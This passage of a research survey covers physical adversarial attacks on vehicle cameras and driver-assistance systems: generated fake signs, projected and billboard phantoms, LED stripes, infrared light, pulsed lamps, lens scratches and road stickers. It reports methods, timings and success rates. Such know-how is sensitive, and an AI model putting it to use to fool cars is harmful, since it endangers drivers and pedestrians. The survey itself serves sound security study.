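Sato and colleagues introduced a way to make counterfeit signs with an image generator in *Intriguing Properties of Diffusion Models* (2024). As *MAGIC* (2024) explains, the method starts from a description of a stop sign and alters its shape, colour, text or surface pattern. People may no longer recognise the resulting picture as a stop sign, but detectors often still do, probably because generators and detectors both pick up subtle regularities in photographs that people do not use. The attacker does not need to optimise the picture against a particular detector. Sato and colleagues printed some of these pictures and tested them on a Tesla Model 3, which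 detected 73% of them as stop signs.

Other researchers had less success with the same method. In the comparison with the nested poster, the method's pictures fooled the eight detectors in 15% of the digital scenes on average, or 46% when the pictures contained the word "STOP". The figures are not directly comparable, because a car can display a sign after detecting it in a few frames during an approach, while the digital test counted every scene separately.

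The same comparison introduced DiffSign (2025), which combines a generator with the older optimisation approach. The generator turns random noise into a picture, and a surrogate detector scores it. DiffSign then adjusts the starting noise to raise the score until the detector's confidence passes its threshold. A second term in the loss uses CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a text, to keep the picture close to a harmless description such as a ghost. Without that term, the attack still worked in 89% of digital tests, but the word "STOP" often reappeared in the pictures.

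Image generators are best at drawing signs that are common in their training data. DiffSign succeeded in 82% of digital tests with stop signs but in only 15% with Chinese speed limit signs, which are rare in that data. The researchers raised the success rate for the speed limit signs to 83% by starting from a picture of the real sign instead of random noise.

They also removed one feature at a time from the description of a stop sign and compared people with a detector. Without the word "STOP", only 19% of people's answers identified a stop sign, while the detector still found one in 82% of cases. Removing the shape or the colour reduced the detector's rate further, to 62% and 69% respectively. People rely more on the word and the detector relies more on the shape and colour, so an attacker can remove the word and keep the features the detector uses.

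DiffSign's disguise is only partly convincing. In a survey of 121 people, 21% took a DiffSign picture for a real stop sign, compared with 90% for a genuine one. However, only 41% thought such a picture was likely to appear in daily life. That was still higher than the 12% to 14% for older noise patterns.

In outdoor tests with 60 cm square posters at distances of up to 30 m, DiffSign succeeded in an average of 83.3% of frames. The false stop sign worked in 85% of frames in sunshine and 48% at night, while the false 5 km/h limit stayed above 96% in all conditions. The researchers then drove two unnamed production cars past the posters in sunny weather, ten times for each arrangement, while an observer in the back watched the displays. After each run they moved the car away until the sign had cleared from its memory. The cars displayed the false sign in 97% of runs.

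That figure covers only two vehicles and two kinds of sign, a 5 km/h limit and a warning of children crossing. The researchers counted a run as successful when the sign appeared on a display, and they did not report that either car slowed down. They tested braking only in a simulator, where a false stop sign made with DiffSign stopped the car in all ten runs and signs made with the older methods never stopped it. The simulated car detected the nested poster only at short range, too late to affect the driving.

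### Patches that work at night

Headlights often spoil printed patterns. Jia and colleagues found that reflections at night could cover the pattern, and that their false 5 km/h sign and their change from 40 to 60 almost stopped working within 10 m of the camera. *Adversarial Retroreflective Patches* (2024) describes an attack that uses headlights, with patches of retroreflective material placed on a sign. This material, which makes real road signs shine in headlights, sends light back towards its source. The patches therefore return the car's own light to the camera behind the windscreen, and the bright areas interfere with the detection of the sign.

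The patches are hard to notice until headlights reach them, so someone inspecting the sign in daylight might miss them. In a preliminary study, the attack succeeded 100% of the time in digital simulation and at most 90% of the time in physical experiments. The researchers mention no test on a production car in their summary.

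## Projected images and digital billboards

An ordinary picture of a stop sign can affect a detector just as a real one does. In *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020), Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues, a team based mainly at Ben-Gurion University of the Negev in Israel, used projectors and a video screen to show such pictures to two commercial driver-assistance systems. They use the term phantoms for images without depth that a system treats as real objects. A phantom is an appearing attack, but it contains no computed pattern. As Moiseev (2021) notes in *Tesla and Mobileye autopilots duped by “phantoms”*, the attacker shows the car an unaltered image and doesn't need to know how the software works. The image can also disappear after a fraction of a second, unlike a sticker, which stays on a sign until someone removes it.

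### Why a flat image counts as an object

A detector learns which outlines, edges and colours go with each label in its training photographs. If those photographs include no projected signs labelled as false, the network is not trained to distinguish a sign from a picture of one. Such errors also happen without an attacker. *bAdvertisement* (2022), a study of printed advertisements, reproduces images of a Tesla that mistook a Burger King sign for a stop sign and the moon for a yellow traffic light.

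Software can't determine from a single frame that a phantom sign is too small unless it also works out how far away the sign is. A sign 15 cm wide and 5 m away covers as much of the picture as one 60 cm wide and 20 m away.

Measuring depth should expose a pedestrian projected on the road, because there is only flat asphalt where the person appears to stand. The Tesla Model X in the experiments had radar and ultrasonic sensors as well as cameras, yet it still braked for a projected pedestrian. On the project page for *Phantom of the ADAS*, the researchers infer from the car's behaviour that it probably follows a "better safe than sorry" policy, acting on the camera's detection even if no other sensor confirms it. Such a policy would help protect real pedestrians whom only the camera detects. Ben Nassi told WIRED that ignoring unconfirmed detections would probably cause some accidents.

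Depth measurements are less helpful for detecting fake traffic signs, because real signs are also flat. If a stop sign appears on a billboard, radar or lidar would confirm a solid panel at that distance. To reject the sign, the software would have to detect that it is part of a larger picture or that a stop sign makes no sense in that place.

A phantom can be brief because the software has to react quickly to real signs. Tesla's training clips run at 36 frames per second. At that rate, a sign shown for 0.4 seconds appears in about 14 frames, and Wu and colleagues' simulated car needed only three.

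### Projected speed limits and a Mobileye warning device

The most detailed measurements concern the Mobileye 630 PRO, an add-on device for cars with a windscreen camera and a small display that warns the driver and shows speed limits. It can't brake or steer. *MobilBye* (Nassi, Ben-Netanel and colleagues, 2019) first reported tests of it, and a workshop paper, *Spoofing Mobileye 630's Video Camera Using a Projector* (Nassi, Nassi and colleagues), followed in 2021. The researchers placed a portable projector about 2.5 m from a white screen and drove a Renault Captur fitted with the device in a straight line at about 25 km/h.

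To test a driver-assistance device, researchers varied one property of a projected road sign at a time. The device did not detect signs less than 16 cm in diameter. It detected larger ones from about 5 to 16 m away, depending on their size. Changing the colours made no difference, even when a speed limit sign was black and white. The device rejected all seven of the wrong shapes they tried, including a triangle, a hexagon and a star.

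The researchers also projected 21 speed limits, most of which no real sign would show. The device ignored 15 of them and displayed a number for the other six:

| Projected limit | Displayed limit |
|---|---|
| 5 | 5 |
| 69 | 60 |
| 71 | 70 |
| 88 | 80 |
| 180 | 110 |
| 190 | 110 |

The pattern suggests that the software matched each sign to the most similar one it knew, if any was similar enough. A separate test suggests that the software did not compare the result with the type of road. The researchers projected a 90 km/h sign from a drone onto a building beside a city street with a 30 km/h limit, and the device in the passing car displayed 90.

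*bAdvertisement* found that a Mobileye 630 PRO also registered a traffic sign as genuine when it was embedded in a printed advertisement. The paper concluded that the device's detection took neither colour nor context into account. An attacker could add the sign at the printing house without going near the road.

### How size, brightness and distance limit a projection

The optics of a projector explain much of what the researchers found. *Transient Adversarial 3D Projection Attacks on Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2024) defines the throw ratio as the distance from the projector to the surface divided by the width of the image. The width and brightness of the image are therefore:

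width = distance / throw ratio

brightness on the surface = light output / area of the image

Moving the projector twice as far away doubles the image's width and height, so the same light covers four times the area and the image is a quarter as bright. A larger sign is visible to the car from farther away, but it is also dimmer.

The projected image must also be bright enough to stand out from the surrounding light. A projector that emits 1,000 lumens and spreads them over 2 square metres adds 500 lux to the surface. Street lighting typically provides around 10 lux and direct sunlight around 100,000, so the same projection is easy to see at night and practically invisible in the sun. Nassi and colleagues drove past their projected sign 20 times for every hour of the day. The device could detect it at any hour, but the attack worked best in the evening and at night. They said a better projector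 might raise the success rate. Their white screen also suited the attack better than most roadside surfaces, since leaves and bricks distort the image.

According to Nassi and colleagues, a projected pedestrian is unlikely to trigger the device's pedestrian warning, because the warning works only in daylight, when projections are faintest.

### What the Tesla did

The team tested the Tesla Model X with two generations of its driver-assistance computer, HW 2.5 and HW 3. They ran the projection test with HW 2.5, on a road closed with permission from local authorities. They projected a pedestrian onto the asphalt and drove towards it with cruise control set to 18 mph (29 km/h). The car showed the pedestrian on its dashboard and automatically braked to 14 mph (23 km/h). This was a moderate slowdown according to the speeds the researchers reported, although some press accounts describe it as a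 stop. They did not project from a drone in this test because local rules prohibited flying one near roads.

*Phantom Menace*, a news summary of the team's early experiments, also mentions a speed limit sign projected on a tree and false lane markings on a road. In its reply, Tesla referred to the researchers' manual changes to the car's configuration, which, according to the summary, meant enabling an experimental stop sign feature. Some of the early results with signs may therefore not apply to the car as delivered, but the objection does not affect the pedestrian test.

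*Demo*, a workshop paper by Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues, describes a billboard test on a Tesla with HW 3. The researchers took a McDonald's advertisement from YouTube and inserted a stop sign into its upper left corner for 500 milliseconds. They played the advertisement on a 42-inch television in the middle of a campus road and drove the car towards it with Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system, engaged. The car detected the sign and stopped in the road. Similarly altered video caused a Mobileye device to give false alerts.

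The team also developed an algorithm that finds where in a video people are least likely to look, so that an attacker can hide the sign there. Yisroel Mirsky, one of the researchers, told WIRED that the driver "won't even notice at all", which seems too strong. Half a second is long enough for someone looking at the screen to see a stop sign, although a driver watching the road could easily miss it.

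### How long a phantom has to last

Published accounts give different timings, mostly because they mix up two systems and two kinds of number. For the Tesla, the team made 24 videos at 24 frames per second and played them on a white screen 2 m in front of the car. In the first video, a stop sign appeared for one frame (about 41 milliseconds) every second. In each later video it stayed one frame longer, up to a full second. The researchers also varied when the sign appeared, so that the result would not depend on when the camera took its pictures. They divided the number of detections by the number of appearances.

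The Tesla detected every sign that lasted longer than 416 milliseconds (ten frames), and may occasionally have detected shorter ones. Ben-Gurion University's copy of WIRED's report, *Split-Second ‘Phantom’ Images Can Fool Tesla’s Autopilot*, rounds this threshold to 0.42 seconds, and Moiseev rounds it to 400 milliseconds.

Both articles give the figure of 125 milliseconds, or three frames, for the Mobileye device. Separate projector tests support this, since 100 milliseconds was enough to fool the device and shorter projections failed. On the project page, the team says a 125-millisecond stop sign stopped the Tesla, which conflicts with the team's measurements unless it was one of the occasional shorter detections. Most likely, the project page gives the Mobileye figure for the Tesla by mistake.

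For the billboard demonstration in the workshop paper, the researchers chose a length of 500 milliseconds, well above the Tesla's threshold. They also describe this as nine frames, which would mean 18 frames per second. At 24 frames per second, nine frames would last only 375 milliseconds, so either the frame count or the duration is probably slightly wrong.

In practice the difference between the two systems is small. At 60 km/h a car travels about 2 m in 125 milliseconds and 7 m in 416 milliseconds, so an attacker could show the phantom and remove it well before the car arrived.

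### How realistic the threat is

The researchers argue that phantoms are easier to use than stickers because they need no expertise, leave no evidence at the scene and cost a few hundred dollars. That is fair for a projector on a tripod, but someone has to set it up near the road at night, opposite a suitable surface. A drone removes the need to stand there, but it costs more, and using one this way is illegal in many places. The claim about evidence is too broad, because the car's cameras or another driver's dashcam might record the image.

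A digital billboard has fewer physical limits than a projector. It produces its own light and is designed to be readable by day, and one altered advertisement could reach every passing car. But the attacker has to break into the billboard's computer or get the altered video past its operator. *Phantom of the ADAS* cites a 2019 news report of one such break-in, in which men hacked an electronic billboard to show pornography.

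The team tested the attack with a television standing directly in the car's path, not with a real billboard. The screen was only about 52 cm high, so the stop sign was smaller than a real one. A highway billboard is much larger but stands to the side, often high above the road. The researchers told WIRED that the attack could easily be adapted to billboards, which is plausible but unproven.

Charlie Miller, then a security specialist at the robotaxi company Cruise, told WIRED that the attack would not have worked on most truly autonomous cars, because their lidar measures distance and speed regardless of what a billboard shows. The researchers did not test such cars. Miller's argument is convincing for a projected pedestrian, but to reject a sign shown on a solid panel, the car would also need software that compares the panel's shape with that of a real sign.

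The biggest uncertainty is the age of the tested systems. Tesla has since changed the Model X's software many times and removed the radar from its North American cars. The radar was a possible check on the cameras, but it did not prevent the error in 2020, so its removal does not necessarily make newer cars easier to fool. The Mobileye 630 PRO is an add-on device, so its results are weak evidence about the Mobileye systems that carmakers build into new vehicles. The DiffSign posters fooled more recent production cars, so at least some later systems still accept a flat picture as a sign, but those tests did not include brief images. The defense proposed in the 2020 study is a set of four small networks that check whether a detected sign looks real.

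### The painted wall

In March 2025, a video by Mark Rober, a YouTuber and former NASA engineer, brought the subject to a much larger audience. He drove a Tesla Model Y at a wall painted to look like the road ahead, and the car hit it. *Tesla's Autopilot Fooled by Wile E. Coyote, Engineer Mark Rober* (Rivard, 2025) reports that he compared the Tesla with a Lexus RX specially equipped with lidar, and that the Tesla avoided a pedestrian dummy in several tests. According to the AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Tesla Autopilot Vulnerability Exposed in Demonstration Tests* (2025), the Tesla also failed to detect obstacles in fog and heavy rain.

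The painted wall is a hiding attack because the picture conceals a solid obstacle, whereas a phantom creates a false one. Lidar would measure the distance to the wall whatever was painted on it, but a car with only cameras has to work out from the images that the road ahead is painted on a flat surface.

Critics quoted by The Express Tribune complained that the title of Rober's video implied he had tested Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more advanced Level 2 system, when he had used Autopilot. Some also claimed that no driver-assistance system was engaged when the car hit the wall, and accused him of promoting Luminar, a lidar manufacturer. Rober then published raw footage. NDTV's *YouTuber Puts Elon Musk's Tesla's Autopilot Mode To Crash Test* quotes him as saying that he did not know why the system disengaged 17 frames before the impact, but that his feet were not on the pedals.

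At 30 frames per second, a common video rate, 17 frames last 0.57 seconds. A car travelling at 40 mph (64 km/h) covers about 10 m in that time but needs roughly 20 m to stop, even with full braking. If Rober's account is right, Autopilot had already failed to brake in time when it disengaged. How long Autopilot had been engaged matters more. Tesla Oracle's *Tesla FSD v13 passes the ‘painted wall test’ while FSD v12 fails* (2025), an article on a Tesla fan site, argues that any Tesla would fail if the driver accelerated to about 40 mph and engaged Autopilot just before the wall.

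People in a discussion on Brad Ideas, a blog that covers self-driving cars, also disagreed about whether Autopilot was worth testing. Some argued that nobody should expect Autopilot to handle a painted wall and that Rober should have tested the latest system. Others pointed out that many older Teslas were still on the road. ZME Science's *A Cartoonish Crash Test Raises Real Questions About Tesla's Autopilot* noted that Full Self-Driving relies on the same camera-based approach.

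Kyle Paul, a Tesla owner and YouTuber, repeated the painted-wall test with Full Self-Driving. Tesla Oracle reports that version 12 failed in a Model Y with the AI3 computer (Tesla's newer name for HW 3, which was used in the billboard test), and that version 13 passed. Tesla offered version 13 only for its newer AI4 computer, which also comes with better cameras, so the test can't show whether the software or the hardware made the difference. The test was also informal, and Paul used only one type of wall. It suggests that a newer Tesla can detect a painted wall that an older one misses, but it did not include a projected pedestrian or a stop sign on a billboard.

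## Light aimed at the camera

Some attacks exploit the way a camera turns light into an image. They use light that people cannot see or that means nothing to them, unlike projected signs and painted walls, which people can also recognise. Some shine the light straight into the lens, while others shine it on a road sign, which reflects it to the camera.

The crudest method is to blind the camera with a strong, steady beam. Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2025) point out in *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* that this disables the whole vision system and that the attacker has to keep the beam on the camera of a moving car. Software can also easily recognise a blank picture as a fault, but a wrong picture that still looks usable is harder to catch. Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026) warn in *Lights, Camera, Attack* that a car may keep relying on a camera that produces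 such pictures because nothing signals a failure.

### Stripes from a rolling shutter

Many car cameras, including Tesla's, have a rolling shutter, which exposes the rows of a picture one after another from top to bottom. If a lamp flickers in the meantime, some rows collect more of its light than others, and horizontal stripes appear in the picture. People at the roadside see a steady lamp, because human eyes stop noticing flicker somewhere between 50 and 90 flashes a second. The spacing of the stripes follows from two times:

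rows per stripe cycle = flicker period / row time

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles*, used a camera with 1,088 rows, each of which starts its exposure 30 microseconds after the row above. A light that repeats its pattern every 3 milliseconds therefore leaves stripes that repeat every 100 rows in the image. Through this camera's lens, a stop sign 76 cm high covers about 150 rows at 20 m, so it would show one and a half cycles.

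Exposure time limits how sharp the stripes can be. A row that collects light for 1 millisecond overlaps in time with the next 33 rows, so the edge of each stripe blurs over about 33 rows. At 4 milliseconds the blur covers 133 rows, nearly the whole sign. This fits what Guo and colleagues measured on a one-tenth-scale model road. Their attack worked at all distances when the exposure was 1/750 of a second or shorter. At 1/500 it worked only when the sign was closer than the equivalent of 17.5 m, and at 1/250 it never produced the intended sign.

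GhostStripe lights a road sign with coloured LEDs. A computer designs the sequence of colours much as it would design a sticker. Keeping the classifier's wrong output steady is harder. If the lamp's cycle doesn't match the camera's frame rate, the stripes drift up or down the picture and the output changes. The sign also grows and moves in the picture as the car approaches, so GhostStripe measures from the roadside how far away the car is and adjusts the timing of the light.

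One version, GhostStripe1, needs no contact with the car, but the attacker cannot choose which wrong sign results. GhostStripe2 can aim for a particular sign because a sensor clipped to the camera's power cable detects when each frame begins. Someone has to install that sensor, and the researchers suggest a dishonest garage. They drove a real car past a stop sign at about 10 km/h in daytime, with the camera behind the windscreen, and compared these versions with simpler ones:

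| Method | Frames with any wrong sign (average) | Frames with the most common or intended wrong sign (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Random coloured stripes | almost 0% | almost 0% |
| Designed stripes without timing control | 54.5% | 22.4% |
| GhostStripe2 without adjustment for the car's movement | 48.2% | 35.3% |
| GhostStripe1 | 81.5% | about 50% |
| GhostStripe2 | at least 89.5% in every run | 83.2% |

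Guo and colleagues' 94% and 97% success rates come from their best runs. Results did not clearly differ between 20 and 30 km/h, but they did vary with distance. GhostStripe2 produced the intended sign in 46.7% of frames at the far end of the road section and in more than 80% within 25 m. In a stationary test, the classifier read a stop sign as an 80 km/h limit in at least 99% of frames, but it read a yield sign correctly in every frame when the researchers had designed GhostStripe1's light without access to the classifier's internals. They attribute the yield sign result to its distinctive inverted triangle.

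Under attack, the detector located the sign as accurately as before but mislabeled it. Strong sunlight overpowers the LEDs, and cameras normally lengthen their exposure in the dark, which would blur the stripes. The attacker also needs the camera's specifications and some access to the classifier, and can deceive only one approaching car at a time.

The researchers used the camera that the Chinese technology company Baidu specifies for Apollo, its self-driving platform. They processed its pictures with a public YOLO detector and a small classifier they had trained on German road signs, not with any carmaker's software. The results show that stripes can be stable enough to matter when the car is moving, but not whether a production car would display the wrong sign.

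Earlier rolling-shutter attacks shone a laser into the camera lens. According to Guo and colleagues, one of these made a detector miss up to 75% of objects and noticeably delayed braking for pedestrians and cyclists in a simulator. Such an attacker has to hit the lens of a moving car, whereas a GhostStripe attacker only has to light a stationary sign.

### Infrared light on road signs

Image sensors also respond to near-infrared light, which people can't see. Most everyday cameras have a filter that blocks it. Zimmer and colleagues report that carmakers often leave the filter out because it adds cost, weakens the picture in the dark and makes lane markings harder to detect. They give the Tesla Model 3 as an example and say that sensing systems from Mobileye and Mercedes are also sensitive to near-infrared light. On a camera without the filter, infrared light reflected from a sign appears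 as a purple or magenta patch, while the driver sees an ordinary sign.

Sato, Bhupathiraju and colleagues (2024), in *Invisible Reflections*, pointed an infrared laser at traffic signs and tested the reflections with four infrared-sensitive cameras and two common designs of sign recognition software. The attack succeeded up to 100% of the time indoors, with everything stationary, and at least 80.5% of the time outdoors, with the camera in a moving vehicle. The researchers needed only the software's outputs to choose where to aim the laser. They tested only pairings of camera and software, so the success rates don't show how a carmaker's complete system would respond.

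A laser spot can lower the software's confidence in the right answer, but it gives the attacker little influence over which wrong answer replaces it. Zimmer and colleagues wanted that influence, since a stop sign read as a 50 km/h limit is more dangerous than one the software fails to identify. They shone an infrared lamp through a transparent film printed with small squares. The squares block the infrared light, so the matching areas of the sign keep their normal colour while the rest shifts, mostly in the camera's red channel.

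The researchers modelled how ambient and infrared light combine on the sign, then optimised the pattern of squares with Expectation over Transformation. The attack succeeded in up to 100% of cases in some conditions, including tests from a vehicle moving at up to 30 km/h. It outperformed earlier infrared and shadow-like attacks by up to 20% and needed up to 65% fewer trial inputs to the model. The equipment cost less than 50 dollars, compared with thousands for a laser set-up.

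These results require a camera without an infrared filter, a car that relies on vision alone, and an attacker who can submit images to the classifier and read its probability for each sign. The researchers suggest that an attacker might get those probabilities from a car's debugging interface. They also expect stored maps to offer little protection, because a car that detects a 20 km/h sign on a road mapped at 80 will probably slow down. That is a guess about how carmakers resolve such conflicts, and it applies only to false limits below the real one.

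A more recent variant uses a spinning infrared display, whose fast-moving lights merge into a complete picture through persistence of vision. *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (2026) presents this as a way to draw a detailed pattern over a sign without a laser or a fixed patch. The attacker can change the pattern, or switch it on only when a particular car approaches.

### Cameras that merge several exposures

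A single exposure cannot capture both a bright sky and a dark road well, so many cameras take several exposures of different lengths in quick succession and merge them, a technique called temporal high dynamic range (HDR). The short exposure preserves detail in bright areas, and the long one collects enough light from dark areas. The merging software relies on the lighting staying the same across the exposures.

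Domeke and colleagues cite one commercial sensor design with exposures of about 0.8, 6.25 and 50 milliseconds. If a patch of road supplies one unit of light per millisecond, the three exposures collect 0.8, 6.25 and 50 units. Dividing each total by its exposure time gives the same brightness, 1. Suppose a lamp flashes during the middle exposure alone and adds 12.5 units. That exposure then holds 18.75 units, which gives a brightness of 3, while the other two still give 1. The software has to combine these contradictory measurements, and the result depends on how its designers handled such conflicts.

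The researchers' attack, FLASH, uses a pulsed lamp aimed at the camera. The lamp does not have to be synchronised with the camera, because exposures of unequal length will usually catch unequal amounts of the pulses. The researchers tested seven cameras indoors, with the lamp 2 m away. Because any bright lamp spoils a picture to some extent, they compared the pulses with a steady light of the same measured brightness and with a light that flashed at random frequencies.

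The cameras reacted differently to the pulsed lamp. On an iPhone 16 Pro, half of the frames were at least 80% darker than under steady light, and about a quarter were that much darker than under random flashing. A Wyze home security camera lost about a third of its frames in both comparisons. In all ten trials with the pulsed lamp, the Wyze camera also switched on its own spotlight or infrared lighting, as it would in the dark. It never did so in ten trials each of steady and random light. Other cameras produced brighter pictures or lost contrast in places. The manufacturers' software is closed, so the researchers could not tell which processing step turns extra light into a darker picture.

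On a camera that takes only one exposure per frame, 27% of frames were still at least 50% darker than under steady light. Merging exposures therefore can't account for the whole effect. The extreme darkening was rare on that camera, however, at 1% of frames in the same comparison.

Distance and daylight weaken the attack considerably. In simulation, the effect dropped sharply beyond about 10 m, and in daylight the picture's brightness changed by less than about 8% even at the closest settings. On the iPhone, brightness changed about a fifth as much at 8 m as at 2 m.

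The test closest to driving used a comma 3X, the device that runs openpilot. The car was parked outdoors, and the lamp stood 3 m directly in front of the camera. In 23% of frames, the image area around a traffic cone was at least 50% darker, and the contrast between the cone and its background fell by up to 90.8%. A speed limit sign and a pedestrian became brighter instead, with glare around them. openpilot's screen normally showed a green path on an empty road and a red one when an object blocked the way, but it showed neither under the pulsed light.

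Domeke and colleagues did not examine openpilot's internal detections, and they do not claim that its object detection or control of the car failed. A car at 50 km/h covers 3 m in about a fifth of a second, so the parked test is weak evidence about a moving car. One effect was a dark horizontal band across the picture. Pulsed light also produces such bands on a rolling shutter, so the band alone does not prove that the merging of exposures caused the problem.

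### Scratches on the lens

An attacker with a few minutes alone with a parked car could alter the camera itself. Earlier researchers stuck translucent printed patterns on lenses. These patterns affect every frame but look out of place to anyone who inspects the camera. In *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026), He, Zhuang and colleagues instead used a small scratch on the lens or its protective cover, which looks like ordinary wear.

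A scratch scatters light mostly in one direction. In diffuse light the effect is faint and the camera works normally, but when a compact bright source shines through the damaged spot, a long streak appears in the picture. The source may be another vehicle's headlights at night or a reflection from its bodywork by day, and the streak then follows that vehicle from frame to frame.

The attack targets monocular depth estimation, in which software judges distance from a single image. One image is not enough to determine distances uniquely, so the software relies on learned cues such as outlines, shading and the point where a car meets the road. A streak near a vehicle disturbs these cues. He and colleagues calculated which scratch would produce a streak in the right place for a given camera, then optimised the scratch over a series of frames, because an attacker cannot adjust it once it is made.

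In digital tests on nuScenes, a public driving dataset, the attack made vehicles appear up to 32% closer or 36% farther away. At those extremes, a car 30 m ahead would seem to be about 20 m or 41 m away, which could cause needless braking or delay necessary braking. Real scratched covers of acrylic and glass caused depth errors well above the normal variation of an undamaged camera. The same scratch also worked in new scenes and on new vehicles, if the vehicles appeared in a similar part of the picture.

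The study covers only the distance estimate, not planning or braking software. A car with radar would also have a second distance measurement to compare. The attack affects a single car, unlike an altered sign, which affects everyone who passes it.

### Emergency lights and lens flare

Bright light can scatter inside even an undamaged lens, causing streaks and patches of colour known as lens flare. The flashing lights of a police car or fire engine produce flare that comes and goes several times in a few seconds. *PaniCar*, the 2025 study by Feldman and colleagues, measured how this affects vehicle detection. As motivation, the researchers count 16 collisions in which Teslas with Autopilot engaged hit parked emergency vehicles, citing the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator. Some of these crashes killed or injured people.

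The researchers fitted flashing lights to an ordinary parked car and filmed it with the lights off and then on. They used a Samsung phone and seven driver-assistance systems: the front camera of a 2023 Tesla Model 3, a Level 2 system from a carmaker the paper calls "manufacturer C", and the five dashcams. They then ran four open-source detectors (YOLO, SSD, RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN) on the footage. All four were trained on COCO, a general collection of labelled photographs.

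With the lights off, the detectors found the car in the Tesla footage with steady confidence above 0.9. With the lights on, the scores fluctuated, and those of YOLO, SSD and Faster R-CNN sometimes dropped below 0.4. In the study's most striking comparison, SSD gave the car a confidence of 0.98 in a frame with the lights off and 0.03 in a frame with the lights on. This comparison covers one detector and two frames from one camera, so it shows how far a score can fall but is weak evidence about the average frame.

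A separate measurement links the swings in confidence scores to the lights. The scores rose and fell about 1.3 times a second. A light sensor pointed at the same lamps in a laboratory recorded a peak at that frequency when the lamps were on, but not when they were off. The scores followed the same rhythm for cars of different colours.

The effect varied with the lamps. The researchers filmed two sets, each with seven flash patterns. With the blue set, Faster R-CNN still found the car with a confidence of 0.9 or more in 90% of frames, but with the red and blue set, 20% of its scores were below 0.4. Colour alone probably doesn't explain the gap, since blue, yellow and red lights had similar effects in another test.

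Darkness made the problem worse. The researchers filmed a car from 5 m away with the phone as evening fell. Faster R-CNN's lowest confidence score was 0.95 in full daylight and 0.59 in the dark. Even 0.59 is above the threshold of 0.3 that Wu and colleagues used, so at that setting the detector would still have detected the car in every frame. Slower shutter speeds made the confidence scores vary more, while the frame rate made no difference. Average confidence was highest at 10 m. At both 3 m and 30 m, the detector missed the car in the worst frames. The researchers tested no farther than 30 m, although a car at 100 km/h needs more than 40 m to stop even with full braking.

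Tracking should help with such brief losses, because trackers may keep a missed object for three seconds and a full cycle at 1.3 flashes a second lasts only 0.77 seconds. Feldman and colleagues concluded that tracking does not solve the problem, after running three public trackers on top of Faster R-CNN and finding that the scores fluctuated just as much as without them. But they compared confidence scores, and a tracker could still keep the vehicle on the car's list of objects while its score dips.

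The paper also describes how an attacker could cause the hazard deliberately, by setting up emergency lights beside a road to disrupt passing cars or switching them on for a particular one. This would be a hiding attack that requires no computed pattern or knowledge of the car. The experiments do not include such an attack on a moving car.

The study's main limitation is that it did not test the detectors inside the cars, because the researchers had no access to the carmakers' software. Tesla's training footage may include many emergency vehicles at night, while the general photographs used to train public detectors probably include few. Feldman and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may differ from the real technical causes of the crashes, and ask the industry to repeat the tests on its own detectors.

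The study therefore does not show why Teslas hit parked emergency vehicles. The reports on the 16 collisions, including the cars' own video, are not public. Press accounts name distracted drivers as a primary cause, and the researchers accept that. They also note that flare would not explain why the cars' radar failed to detect the parked vehicles. NHTSA told them that it knew of driver-assistance systems that had not responded appropriately to flashing emergency lights, which makes flare a plausible cause but does not rule out the others.

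## Patterns on the road and on other vehicles

A car that misreads a sign may only show the wrong number on its dashboard. Lane centring, however, keeps a car in the middle of its lane by steering according to the lines in the camera image, so an attacker who changes the road surface can change the car's course. Patterns on another vehicle can distort the car's estimate of that vehicle's position, which can make the car brake for no reason or follow too closely.

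### How lane centring steers a car

Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Dirty Road Can Attack*, describe how a typical system works. The software crops the picture to the road surface, and a neural network marks points along the left and right lane lines. The software then fits a smooth curve through each set of points and averages the two curves:

target path(d) = ½ · [left(d) + right(d)]

Here left(d) and right(d) are the sideways positions of the two lines at distance d ahead. If an attack shifts only the detected left line by 1 m, the target path moves by 0.5 m. A controller calculates the steering angle that would best follow the path, and the car steers towards that angle at a limited rate. In the tested system, the limit was 0.25° every hundredth of a second.

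The steering limit makes a single wrong frame almost harmless. Even if one frame led the controller to request a 90° turn, the steering could move only 1.25° before the next frame arrived, and at 45 mph (72 km/h) the car would drift by at most 0.3 mm.

A lasting error is much more serious. If the steering keeps turning the same way at its maximum rate, the steering angle grows in proportion to time, the heading error with the square of time, and the sideways offset with the cube, so twice as many wrong frames produce about eight times the offset. Many lane detection networks also use information from earlier frames to keep their output steady, so an error in one frame can affect the next.

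Once the car is pointing the wrong way, it continues to drift even if the steering straightens:

sideways offset = speed × time × sin(heading error)

At 100 km/h, a car covers 69.4 m in 2.5 seconds, the driver reaction time that Sato and colleagues used. With a heading error of 1°, it moves 1.21 m sideways in that time. A Toyota RAV4 in the centre of a standard American highway lane has 73.5 cm to spare on each side, so with that error it would reach the line in about 1.5 seconds. On a local road with narrower lanes, it has 28.5 cm on each side.

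The 2.5-second figure comes from a Californian handbook for commercial drivers and refers to braking. Drivers who are only supervising may take longer. Sato and colleagues cite a simulator study of Tesla's Autopilot in which 40% of drivers failed to prevent a crash that came 6.2 seconds after the system stopped working.

### Stickers at a Tesla junction

The first well-known attack on lane centring used stickers on the road to make a Tesla on Autopilot enter the lane for oncoming traffic. Keen Security Lab, a research group at the Chinese technology company Tencent, reported it in *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019). The lab used three stickers and a Model S 75, according to CyberScoop's *‘Small stickers’ were enough to trick a Tesla’s autopilot*. It also steered the car with a gamepad, but that required breaking into the Autopilot computer, while the stickers worked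 on the car's ordinary camera input.

The lab, as quoted by the security company Sophos, considered Autopilot's lane recognition robust in ordinary conditions, without strong light, rain, snow or dust. It saw the weakness in the steering decision, which Autopilot based on the detected lines alone. Tesla replied that a driver can override Autopilot at any time.

Jing, Tang and colleagues described the method more fully in *Too Good to Be Safe*, a paper at the 2021 USENIX Security conference. Some of its authors worked at Keen Lab, and they used the same car model and software version as the 2019 research, so the two publications are weak evidence of independent replication.

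The team could not inspect the neural network itself. However, they worked out where the car's computer stored each camera picture and the resulting image of detected lane lines, so they could insert altered pictures and read the output. This is a black-box attack, but with far more access than a view of the dashboard gives. They described each possible marking by its size, position, angle and brightness, and a search algorithm looked for the one with the highest score:

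score = visibility of the false lane line in the output / visibility of the marking in the picture

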